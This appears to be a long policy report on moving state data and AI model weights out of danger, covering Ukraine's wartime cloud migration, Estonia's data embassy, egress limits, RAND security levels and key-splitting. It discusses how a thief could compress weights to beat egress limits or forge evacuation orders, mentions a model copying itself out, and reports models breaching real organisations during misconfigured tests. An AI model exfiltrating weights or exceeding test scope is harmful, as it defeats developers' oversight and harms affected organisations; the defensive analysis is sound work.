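Amazon counts 42 government authorities, 24 universities, dozens of companies and a remote-learning school with hundreds of thousands of displaced children. The Los Angeles Times reported 27 ministries and 18 universities, probably from an earlier count. Amazon had a commercial interest in the story, but Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, later gave a similar account, saying that the state had moved more than 100 registers and other systems to the cloud, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

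### The law that did not yet allow it

Article 11 of Ukraine's Law on Cloud Services, dated 17 February 2022, forbids public bodies to process state registers in data centres outside Ukraine. The law also included a six-month delay and took effect only on 16 September 2022, as Ukraine's digital ministry confirms. Amazon, the Los Angeles Times and Fedorov nevertheless all credit the law, which parliament passed a week before the invasion, with letting the government move its data abroad.

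On 8 March, Resolution 42 of Ukraine's central bank let banks keep customer data in clouds whose equipment was in the EU, Britain, the United States or Canada. On 12 March the cabinet let state and local authorities put their systems in foreign clouds, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. On 15 March parliament passed Law 2130-IX, which allowed registers to run abroad during martial law and for six months afterwards. The law also required authorities to make encrypted copies on separate physical media, which they could store in Ukrainian embassies.

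The Snowballs had reached Ukraine about two weeks before the cabinet's decision. Officials may have sent registers abroad before any rule clearly allowed it, or they may have filled the devices and held them until the rules changed. Neither Amazon nor The Stack says when the first data left the country. Law 2130-IX may also have come late, since it was to take effect the day after publication and the earliest publication in its official record is dated 30 June. The cabinet's decision presumably allowed transfers in the meantime. A government can take that risk because it can change the rules afterwards, whereas a company that sends controlled data or equipment abroad without permission depends on the regulator being lenient.

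Cabinet Resolution 1500 set fuller rules on 30 December 2022. An authority that wants to use a foreign cloud needs the consent of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which has ten working days to answer. After moving a system, the authority has five working days to give the state communications service the provider's name and the data centre's address. It must encrypt confidential data, and only the register's owner and administrators may have the keys. If it sends a whole system abroad, its representatives must take part in the move, and the encryption hardware may need an export permit.

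A system also keeps its security certificate after the move if its protective software is unchanged and the new provider has an international certificate. This saves a lot of time, but every certified building then counts as equally safe. That may be good enough for an encrypted land register, but not for model weights that the new site has to decrypt and run.

Ukraine's government originally required authorities to move their data back within six months of the end of martial law. In February 2025 it dropped that requirement, so registers can stay abroad in peacetime. By then the emergency exception had lasted three years, and returning the data would have meant a second migration, to buildings Russia could still hit.

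### PrivatBank's 43 days

PrivatBank has more than 18 million retail customers, and its machines handle over half of Ukraine's cash withdrawals. PrivatBank (2023) says Russian rockets landed within 200 metres of its data centre in February 2022. Its backup site was also in the war zone, according to Nextgov's *How a push to the cloud helped a Ukrainian bank keep faith* (2023).

The rules had barred the bank from putting customers' sensitive data in another company's cloud. Mariusz Kaczmarek, its chief operating officer, told The National (2023) that the bank obtained a special waiver, started migrating on 10 March and finished in 43 days. The waiver was probably Resolution 42, which the central bank adopted on 8 March and which covered every bank. AWS said such a migration typically takes a financial institution more than a year.

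The bank and AWS agree that PrivatBank moved about 270 applications from 3,500 servers, but they disagree about some of the other numbers.

| | PrivatBank | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Data moved | more than 6 petabytes | 4 petabytes |
| Time taken | 43 days, or "less than in 45 days" | under 45 days, or 2 months |
| Applications | over 270, described as critical | 270 in one account, 500 in another |

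The two-month figure comes from AWS's *PrivatBank case study*, which claims the bank moved all its applications in that time. AWS's second account, which covers 500 applications and 9,000 virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer), probably describes the whole migration. PrivatBank says it moved its remaining services by the end of October 2022. The 43 days therefore seem to cover the critical applications, roughly half the total, and the whole migration took nearly eight months. That is still very fast, particularly as fewer than ten of the bank's IT staff knew how to build on AWS when they started.

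If all the data went over the network in the 43 days, the average rate was between 9 and 13 gigabits a second. CDEK's two dedicated links between Novosibirsk and Moscow could have carried that. Making 270 applications work on unfamiliar machines was presumably harder. Maxwell told Nextgov that PrivatBank moved all its data at once, whereas most companies move in stages and learn from the early ones. The bank had a good reason to do this, since both of its own sites were in danger.

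As a condition, Resolution 42 required banks to make sure that the central bank and the deposit insurance fund could still get the information they needed from the foreign provider, including how it was processing the data. This let supervisors keep access to the data after giving up control over where it was.

PrivatBank may still have depended partly on Kyiv after the move. A representative of an internet exchange said that a strike on the city's Parkovyi data centre in September 2026 had caused failures at one large bank. RTVI guesses that this was PrivatBank, because Ukrainians were complaining on social media about its service. If so, the bank still relied on something in the building, perhaps only a network connection.

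### MiroHost and its neighbours

On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre that housed equipment for Oleksandr Olshansky's hosting company, MiroHost. (The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* gives the date as 24 September.) The staff were in a shelter elsewhere. According to Stokel-Walker, only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian site.

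That sounds like a very successful failover, in which 95% of customers lost their servers in Kyiv and restarted abroad. But just after the strike, Olshansky said that about 95% of MiroHost's customers operated outside Ukraine and that their services were running as usual, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). If he meant that their servers were already abroad, they did not need to fail over. The affected 5% would then be nearly everyone whose service was in Kyiv, and the reserve capacity had not yet restored their service.

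Both accounts support moving before a strike, but they differ on whether paid reserve capacity can take over within hours. Datagroup, a Ukrainian telecoms company, is a better example for that question. An attack on 25 September damaged its Kyiv data centre, and the company said all its services continued from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). RTVI reports that most services at another Kyiv site, BeMobile, also moved to reserve sites because their operators had kept copies of the data.

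Cosmonova fared worse when two strikes shut down its data centre, taking several television channels off the air and disabling the video players on the public broadcaster's website. CityHost, another hosting company, lost equipment and announced that it was trying "in emergency mode" to deploy its backups on machines abroad. It evidently had no machines ready to run them, and it could not say how long the deployment would take.

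By then Ukrainian providers had faced the threat for four and a half years. Anatolii Frolenkov of the internet exchange 1-IX told the Kyiv Independent that providers can spread their equipment over several places, including abroad. This is expensive, so many still lack enough backup.

### A room in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps some of its most important public records only in digital form, and a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 showed how vulnerable the country was. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to host Estonian data and information systems there. Estonia put copies of ten priority databases, including the population, land and business registers and the official publication of its laws, in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. The arrangement is commonly called a data embassy.

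The treaty makes the Estonian premises inviolable, so Luxembourg officials may enter only with the approval of an authorised Estonian representative. Luxembourg cannot search the premises or requisition what they contain, and its courts cannot order a seizure to settle a debt. Estonia controls the systems inside and decides who can access the data.

Estonia's data embassy treaty with Luxembourg provides protection that a contract cannot. A country normally has jurisdiction over the servers on its territory, so its police can search a data centre and its judges can order the operator to hand over a disk. Ukraine's cloud law requires contracts with public bodies to use Ukrainian law and courts, which binds the cloud provider in a dispute with its customer but doesn't bind a prosecutor in the country where the servers are. The Vienna Convention of 1961 protects embassies and their archives,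 but it was far from clear that it would cover a state's tax records in a data centre outside the embassy, so Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to protect them in a separate treaty.

A government can get similar protection more cheaply by keeping encrypted disks in an ordinary embassy, which Ukraine's March 2022 law allowed. An embassy has a safe and diplomatic immunity, but it rarely has the power or cooling to run many servers, so it suits a copy that the government hopes never to use.

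No attack has forced Estonia to govern from Luxembourg, so its data embassy has had a much easier test than Ukraine's improvised one. The two countries, the bank and the hosting company had settled very different amounts beforehand:

| | Legal permission | Machines elsewhere | Copies | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian registers | After the invasion began | AWS's existing data centres | Started within days of the invasion | Rules published ten months later |
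| PrivatBank | Two days before it started | AWS's existing data centres | Critical systems first, the rest by October | Not disclosed |
| MiroHost | No special permission reported | Reserved before the strike | Most customers already served from abroad | Not disclosed |
| Estonia | Treaty signed in peacetime | Its own systems in Luxembourg | Kept there routinely | Under Estonian control |

Ukraine had arranged little in advance, but it was lucky that AWS had plenty of ordinary servers outside the country and was willing to help at once. An AI developer could find storage for its weights just as easily, but it would have to reserve the scarcer AI chips beforehand, as MiroHost did with its servers.

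### Could a data embassy hold an AI model?

A company cannot sign a treaty, and Estonia's treaty covers the Estonian state's own data. The simplest way to extend the idea to model weights would be for the company's government to keep an encrypted copy in its data embassy on the company's behalf. The files would need very little storage space, but the company would have to trust its government with them and settle beforehand who held the keys and who could order their use.

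Some countries have tried to protect private companies' data directly. Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 lets the government designate foreign states. Data that a designated state's residents and companies keep in Bahraini data centres then falls under that state's laws and courts. The decree was meant to attract cloud business, and it addresses a real concern about foreign courts, but it offers no protection against drone attacks like those that affected Amazon's customers in Bahrain in 2026.

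Saudi Arabia went further in April 2025, when its communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law with three models. A *private hub* is a data centre for a foreign government's exclusive use, similar to Estonia's arrangement. In an *extended hub*, a company runs the data centre under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a foreign government, and can serve other customers from it under that government's law. In a *virtual hub*, a provider in Saudi Arabia hosts customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state, with no need for separate foreign premises. France and the United Arab Emirates also announced plans in February 2025 for "virtual data embassies" to support AI and cloud computing in both countries.

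An extended hub could plausibly hold a private developer's models. But despite its title, the Saudi draft is mainly about whose law applies to a data centre and its contents, and it was written for stored data. Unlike a land register, a running model can write malicious software or send instructions to other computers. Luxembourg risked very little when it promised to stay out of Estonia's room, but a host that made the same promise about a room full of AI chips would give up the right to inspect a site that could cause harm on its own territory.

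The host would still have considerable practical power. It supplies the electricity, data lines and cooling water, and it controls the border, so it could stop the model without entering the data centre. It could also threaten to do so in a dispute with the home state unrelated to AI. A treaty would have to list the circumstances in which the host may cut the power, because otherwise the developer would escape one danger but depend on a government that can shut down its model.

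Weights in a data embassy stay within the home state's reach, and the embassy usually extends that reach. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a court can order a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data that it controls, even if the servers are abroad. An extended hub under American law would add American authority over the site itself. A Russian data embassy would not protect a Russian company from temporary state management under Decree No. 604, because the manager could send new orders to the staff there. The company would need a host willing to resist the Russian government, but a host that signs a data embassy treaty promises not to.

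Estonia's model fits AI worst when it comes to inspection. If the premises are inviolable, the host's AI regulator, outside evaluators and the country that licensed the chips all need the home state's permission to enter. Regulators would keep some powers, because these apply to the company rather than the building. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, wherever the servers are. But testing a model remotely does not reveal what else is running at the site or whether someone has made another copy of the weights.

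Ukraine's rules offer a better starting point for oversight than Estonia's treaty. The central bank allowed data to leave on condition that supervisors could still access it, and Resolution 1500 requires a prompt report of the new address. A government could attach both conditions to the relocation of model weights, and the host country could agree by treaty to admit named inspectors. The government should also approve the destination in peacetime. The SBU's ten working days are reasonable for an ordinary application, but in September 2026 Russia hit MiroHost, Datagroup and Cosmonova within four.

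## Moving model weights: quick to copy, hard to protect on the way

PrivatBank moved at least 4 petabytes of data out of Ukraine. The weights of a large AI model might be 4,000 times smaller, so a developer with a fast connection could copy them to another country within 15 minutes. But developers try to make weights hard to copy out of their data centres, so an owner trying to save a model from an attack faces the same obstacles as a thief.

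### How big the files are

Developers rarely publish the parameter counts of their best models, but suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, slower than most home broadband, the transfer takes about nine days.

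A checkpoint is much bigger, because resuming a training run takes more than the current weights. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, rounded so that the chips can calculate quickly
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which indicates how the latest batch of training data should change the weight
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because many tiny changes would otherwise disappear in the rounding
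- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares, which help to set the size of the next change

During training, the machines hold 16 bytes in memory for each parameter. For a trillion parameters, that is 16 terabytes, which would take about 3.6 hours to send at the faster rate. A saved checkpoint can be smaller because it can omit the gradient, which the machines can recalculate, and the rounded weight, which they can recreate from the precise one. That leaves 12 bytes per parameter. A developer could also leave out the averages and still restart training, but the run would probably lose some progress while they built up again.

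| What leaves the site | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights squeezed to 1 bit per parameter | 125 GB | under 2 minutes | 28 hours |
| Weights at 1 byte per parameter | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| Checkpoint at 16 bytes per parameter | 16 TB | 3.6 hours | 148 days |

### Why an egress limit delays the owner more than the thief

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At 10 megabits a second, a site could still send out about 200 thousand-word answers every second, or 18 million a day. A big public service would need more than that, especially if it also sends images. The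 paper suggests compressing text heavily so that developers can set tighter limits, and letting the most capable models give only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply.

Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called them "preliminary" and gave no figure for the rate. Anthropic expected to lower the rate over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before the security team noticed. Its public announcement explained that the system could detect a theft from the unusual traffic and block it. An evacuation would produce equally unusual traffic, so a system that works properly should block that too, unless someone has set it to allow the transfer.

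*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and security specialists, is stricter. It would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit inside a single building. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave, and anything too large to send at that rate would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't specify the rate, but an operator that followed it would at least have decided in advance to move its weights by courier.

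Security specialists interviewed for RAND's 2024 report disagreed about whether rate limits are worthwhile. Some thought they were extremely useful and not much of a burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

A thief can also make do with a damaged copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that an attacker could probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter if it could retrain the model afterwards. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could send that copy in 28 hours, while the owner would need nine days to send the intact weights and nearly five months to send a full checkpoint. If the owner lowered the bandwidth limit so that the compressed theft took nine days, sending the intact weights would take 74 days. The owner could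 send a compressed copy first, but would then have a worse model or have to use scarce chip time to repair it.

Lifting the limit in an emergency would let the operator move the weights quickly, but it would also give attackers a reason to fake or cause an emergency. Hackers who are already inside the network but can't get the weights past the limit might forge an evacuation order or bribe someone who can issue one. A state with drones could create a real emergency, since a near miss might be enough to make the operator lift the limit. Nobody is known to have tried this, but it would cost little compared with the value of a frontier model. A standing emergency exemption would also go against Anthropic's stated aim of reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

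An operator could narrow the exemption by opening the line only to one address agreed in advance and encrypting the weights beforehand with a key that only the destination has. It could also require several people to approve the opening, and shut down all running models first, because Thiergart and colleagues count a model that copies itself out as a kind of insider threat. A hacker who triggered a false alarm would then get at most an unreadable file, provided that the destination was secure and the encryption software worked. This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives up an egress limit's main attraction, that it holds even if the software and the staff have failed.

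### RAND's five security levels

A government that can hit a data centre with drones can probably also send capable hackers. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it, so a developer at SL4 also has everything required for SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure that affects a move |
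|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Never send weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Require several people to authorise sensitive access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limit the output rate in hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep no back-up way of recovering a lost key |

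RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In its later design for highly secure inference data centres, RAND thinks developers can now build SL5 sites with proven technology. But those sites only run finished models, with limited connections and fixed software, so they would not help a developer that wants to keep training. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Six months is a long time in a war, and the target assumes the developer has already built the right facilities and ordered the right hardware.

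In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that the estimate was her own, since companies do not publish this information. It is now well over a year old, and some developers have probably improved since. Anthropic deliberately chose not to cover state hackers who target the company specifically, or sophisticated insiders, in its 2025 protections. On the public evidence, a developer moving its weights to escape a state's drones would be relying on security that was not designed to stop that state's hackers.

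### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

The best-documented case of people carrying AI data across a border by hand was unrelated to war. In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre because American export controls kept it from buying such chips at home.

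Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports the 80 terabytes as the amount on each of the 60 drives, which would make 4.8 petabytes in total. The Journal's wording fits a total of 80 terabytes better. That total is also more plausible because it works out to about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary amount for a hard drive.

The engineers flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They must have had in mind a connection far slower than 10 gigabits a second, at which 80 terabytes would take only 18 hours. At about 120 megabits a second, the transfer would take two months. If the journey took a day from door to door, the four suitcases carried data at an average of 7.4 gigabits a second, about 60 times as fast as the 120-megabit connection. A 16-terabyte checkpoint would fit on 12 such drives, in one suitcase with room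 to spare.

The preparation took much longer than the flight. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected big changes to be hard to make once the data was abroad. A developer evacuating a checkpoint could skip most of this if the new cluster closely resembled the old one. If its chips or network were different, engineers would have to do similar work after the attack.

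The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. In 2024 the company had packed its drives in a single piece of luggage, but in 2025 it split them between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. In June 2025 Malaysia's government said it was checking the media reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). A developer fleeing an attack would have less to hide, but a customs officer could still hold its drives for a week or take them into another room.

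Huang and Lin relied on unnamed people involved in such trips, and they do not mention whether the engineers encrypted the drives. As far as is known, nobody was trying to steal them. The case is good evidence that a few people can carry this much data on an ordinary flight, but weak evidence about whether they could protect a frontier model on the way.

### Network, courier or a copy sent in advance

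An owner can send weights to another site over a network, ship them on encrypted drives, or store an encrypted copy there in advance and release the key when it needs the model. The times in the table are for one terabyte of weights.

| | Time after the decision to move | Who the owner has to trust | What an attacker gets if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 9 days at 10 megabits | Whoever can lift the egress limit, and the staff and equipment at both ends | An unreadable recording if it only taps the line; the weights if it controls a machine at either end |
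| Encrypted drives | About 3 hours of copying, plus the journey | Couriers, and whoever holds the key | Unreadable drives, or the weights if the key travels with them |
| Copy sent in advance | Minutes | The key holders, for as long as the copy exists | Unreadable files, or the weights if enough key holders are careless or dishonest |

A **network** transfer is the fastest way to move a file that has no copy elsewhere. But it needs a working data line and readable storage, and some of Amazon's Gulf customers could not read their old files after the strikes. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states. Their draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They also leave open how to provide spares for devices that block all traffic when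 they break. Blocking traffic is the safe response to a hacker, but it would stop the evacuation if a blast damaged one of the devices.

**Encrypted drives** can carry weights when the network lines are down, and nobody has to lift the egress limit. Writing one terabyte to an ordinary hard drive at 200 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes, and reading it back takes just as long. A full checkpoint takes no longer if the operator splits it across a dozen or so drives and writes to them all at once. The owner can send two sets by different routes in case one is lost. If a set is lost, good encryption limits the damage to lost time, which was not true of Twitter's unwiped disks.

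Before the drives leave, the owner should calculate a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and send the hash separately. Engineers at the destination can then check that nobody has swapped or edited the weights, which encryption alone does not prove. An altered model might be worse than a missing one, because its owner would keep using it.

**A copy sent in advance** largely removes the conflict with the egress limit, because only the encryption key has to be sent in an emergency. A key is commonly 256 bits long, so the limit would barely delay it, and somebody could even read it out over the phone as 64 characters. This is also the only one of the three options that works if the first strike destroys the storage, because the copy is already outside the danger zone. Ukraine's 2022 law applied a similar idea to state records by allowing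 encrypted copies in its embassies. No AI developer is known to have published such a plan for weights.

The difficulty is deciding who holds the key. If one person has it, that person could leak the model or die in the attack. If two named people must both approve, and each has an 80% chance of being reachable on the day, the owner gets its model back only 64% of the time. The owner can instead split the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. With the same 80% chance for each person, at least three are reachable 94% of the time, and a thief has to corrupt three people instead of two. These figures assume that whether one holder is reachable doesn't depend on whether the others are, which is a reason not to have all five in the city under attack.

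Splitting the key also has to fit with the rest of the security plan, and RAND's SL5 forbids back-up ways of recovering keys because each one is another way in. A developer at that level could perhaps make the split key the *normal* way to unlock the remote copy, but it would have to accept losing the copy if three of the five holders were lost.

The remote copy also goes out of date. This hardly matters for a finished model, which changes only when the developer releases a new version. But a model in training changes constantly, and a line limited to 10 megabits a second carries only 108 gigabytes a day, less than 1% of a 16-terabyte checkpoint. The developer could instead send drives by courier every week, and would then lose at most a week of training plus the delivery time. On the 100,000-chip cluster considered earlier, a week is nearly 17 million chip-hours, so a daily courier would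 soon pay for itself.

A thief who copies the encrypted weights can wait years in the hope that the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable. Re-encrypting the owner's copy with a new key does not protect the stolen one. The risk is small for a model that will be obsolete in two years, but more serious if the weights could still help someone build a weapon in ten years.

Releasing the key for a false alarm is hard to undo as well. Once the machines at the second site have decrypted the weights, the owner has two readable copies to guard and must assume the old key is no longer secret. Key holders who know this may hesitate when the danger is real. They could limit the harm from a false alarm by releasing the key only to machines that have passed a security check, so that the second copy would be in a well-guarded building rather than on someone's laptop.

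For finished models, sending a copy in advance seems clearly best, and storing it costs almost nothing. For training runs, regular couriers are a good second choice, with a narrow network exemption to send the last day's work if the operator has some warning.

### What has to work before the model runs again

Encrypted weights are fairly safe until the machines at the new site decrypt them, so security staff should finish several checks before anyone releases the key.

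A move first requires a correct access list. The old one still includes people who stayed behind, and perhaps passwords left in an abandoned building, but omits the technicians who work at the new site. Anthropic's two-party control requires an employee who needs access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. During a move, this works only if approvers are awake and reachable. Under the American government standard that the SL5 draft builds on, organisations should consider the risks of a two-person rule when public safety needs an immediate response. Temporary accounts are also a danger, because people create them in the first hours and then forget to close them.

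Staff can then **check the hardware** by comparing serial numbers with the inventory and looking for parts or cables that should not be there. Some chips can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the chip's identity and the basic software it started with. A computer elsewhere can verify this record before it sends a key. The SL5 draft requires attestation from every AI chip in a weight enclave. An attestation would reveal altered software on the chip, but not necessarily a listening device hidden next to the rack.

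A developer moving model weights in a hurry may end up in a shared building. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), by a former US Commerce Department official and a law student, describes how short-term contractors swap servers in such buildings and could plant surveillance equipment or altered parts as they do so. Landlords rarely advertise which other tenants share the floor. A US rule from January 2025 would have set safeguards for data centres that store model weights, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. The developer therefore has to inspect the building and ask about other tenants itself.

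The host's own staff need checking as well. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, access approvals and tests by authorised hackers. Outsiders dispute how far this protection reaches even in peacetime. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage teams has to cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A host found a week earlier could promise the same controls, but the developer would hardly have had time to test them.

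Confidential computing, in which chips decrypt weights only inside themselves, would reduce the need to trust the host. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step, but it is unfinished. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's ordinary processor for part of the protection, and vendors do not claim that commercial versions withstand physical attacks, the kind a developer should worry about in an unfamiliar building. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

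Then engineers have to test **network isolation**, including the egress limit. They can easily protect the main network but forget the separate one they use to manage the machines, which IAPS lists as another route for stealing weights. The safest test uses a dummy file of random numbers as large as the real weights. The security team tries to smuggle the file out, and nobody releases the key to the real weights until those attempts have failed. RAND's SL4 measures include both automated and manual attempts of this kind.

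**Monitoring** may take longest to restore. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour compares current activity with normal activity, and a new site has no record of what is normal. Engineers logging in at odd hours and unfamiliar machines exchanging large files constantly set off alarms, and tired staff will be tempted to switch some of them off. It would be better to have people watch all access to the weights for the first few weeks, even if that slows down the repairs.

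Monitoring the machines will not stop staff from revealing the techniques used to build the model. RAND notes that a person can give some of these away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A displaced team working in a borrowed office or a hotel has many opportunities to do both.

Even a developer with time and specialists can get a setup wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). None of this is known to have involved a move, so its relevance to relocation is an inference. These mistakes happened in peacetime, and engineers who rebuild a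 whole site after an attack have many more settings to get right and much less time to check them, so they will probably make more mistakes.

The stronger a developer's security, the more it has to rebuild at a new site. Most SL2 measures are software and rules, which staff can copy there in days. SL5 requires windowless shielded rooms, double doors that let people through one at a time, and special hardware that takes years to develop. If the new hall has none of this, the developer can run the model with less protection or leave it switched off. RAND's SL5 puts security well ahead of availability, which implies leaving it off, but a company losing millions of dollars a day, or a government that wants the model for its war effort, may well run it anyway. The developer could meanwhile serve users with an older, less capable model, whose theft would do less harm.

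## Stargate UAE: dispersing an AI campus whose chips are licensed

A developer that chooses safer sites before it builds does not have to rebuild its security controls in an emergency. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly considering safer sites for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the biggest data centre projects outside the United States. The campus depends on advanced Nvidia chips, and the US government controls who may have them, so the planners have to satisfy American export officials as well as avoid Iranian drones.

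### From one campus to several sites

The two governments announced the campus in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. It was to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles (26 square kilometres), powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the construction. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will run.

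Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would power roughly the 100,000-chip cluster considered earlier. The whole campus could power more than two million such chips and use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister said Stargate UAE would cost more than $30 billion. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, took this to cover all 5 gigawatts, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters figure is more plausible, since OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion.

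Emirati officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted. The location had not been public, though a building site of that size was unlikely to stay secret.

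On 11 September Reuters reported that the single campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground. Six people described the revisions, and four of them mentioned the network. All six spoke anonymously, but they included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, so the story probably does not come from one company with an interest in it. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan.

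G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's specifics were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This doesn't contradict the Reuters story, because the first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection from aerial attack, and the review seems to concern later phases.

An executive at a state-owned AI company said work on the site had never stopped and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Zanon, writing in late October, says everything beyond the first phase is still only planned. He also says Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, made a new threat that month.

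The UAE can therefore disperse most of the campus by changing construction drawings, whereas Germany had to move working aircraft factories in 1944. But the plan does not protect the capacity that already exists, all of which will remain at a location Iran has marked on a map until a second site opens.

Spreading facilities across the UAE forces Iran to find and hit more targets, but they all remain within its reach, as the March strikes on Amazon's data centres showed. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive facilities, in the north and northeast, the part of the country nearest to Iran. Facilities there would have less distance to protect them than those in Abu Dhabi, so they would have to rely on rock.

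### Training one model at several sites

Dispersing a campus reduces its output only slightly if each site runs its own copy of a finished model. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described Stargate UAE mainly in terms of this kind of use, as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models.

Training is harder to split. In each step, the chips calculate a gradient (the suggested change to the weights) from a batch of data. If two sites train the same model together, each processes half the batch, and they have to combine their gradients before the next step.

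At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the calculation for each step takes 20 seconds, exchanging gradients over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second in each direction adds another 160 seconds, so the chips would work for only 20 seconds out of every 180.

The sites can also exchange data less often. In a family of methods called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps. The sites then send one another the total change in their weights and combine the results. Each exchange is about as large as before, but it happens once every 10,000 seconds of training instead of once every 20.

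| Link between two sites | Time for one exchange | Share of time the chips work, exchanging every step | Exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 1% | 86% |
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 11% | 98% |
| 1,000 gigabits a second | 16 seconds | 56% | more than 99% |

These figures are calculated for a hypothetical model and assume that the chips wait during each exchange. Engineers can shorten the wait by compressing the data or by sending some of it while the chips are still working. The right-hand column shows how busy the chips are, not how much the model learns. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and combining them can waste some of the work. A developer would have to measure that loss on its own model, and the loss could matter more than the waiting.

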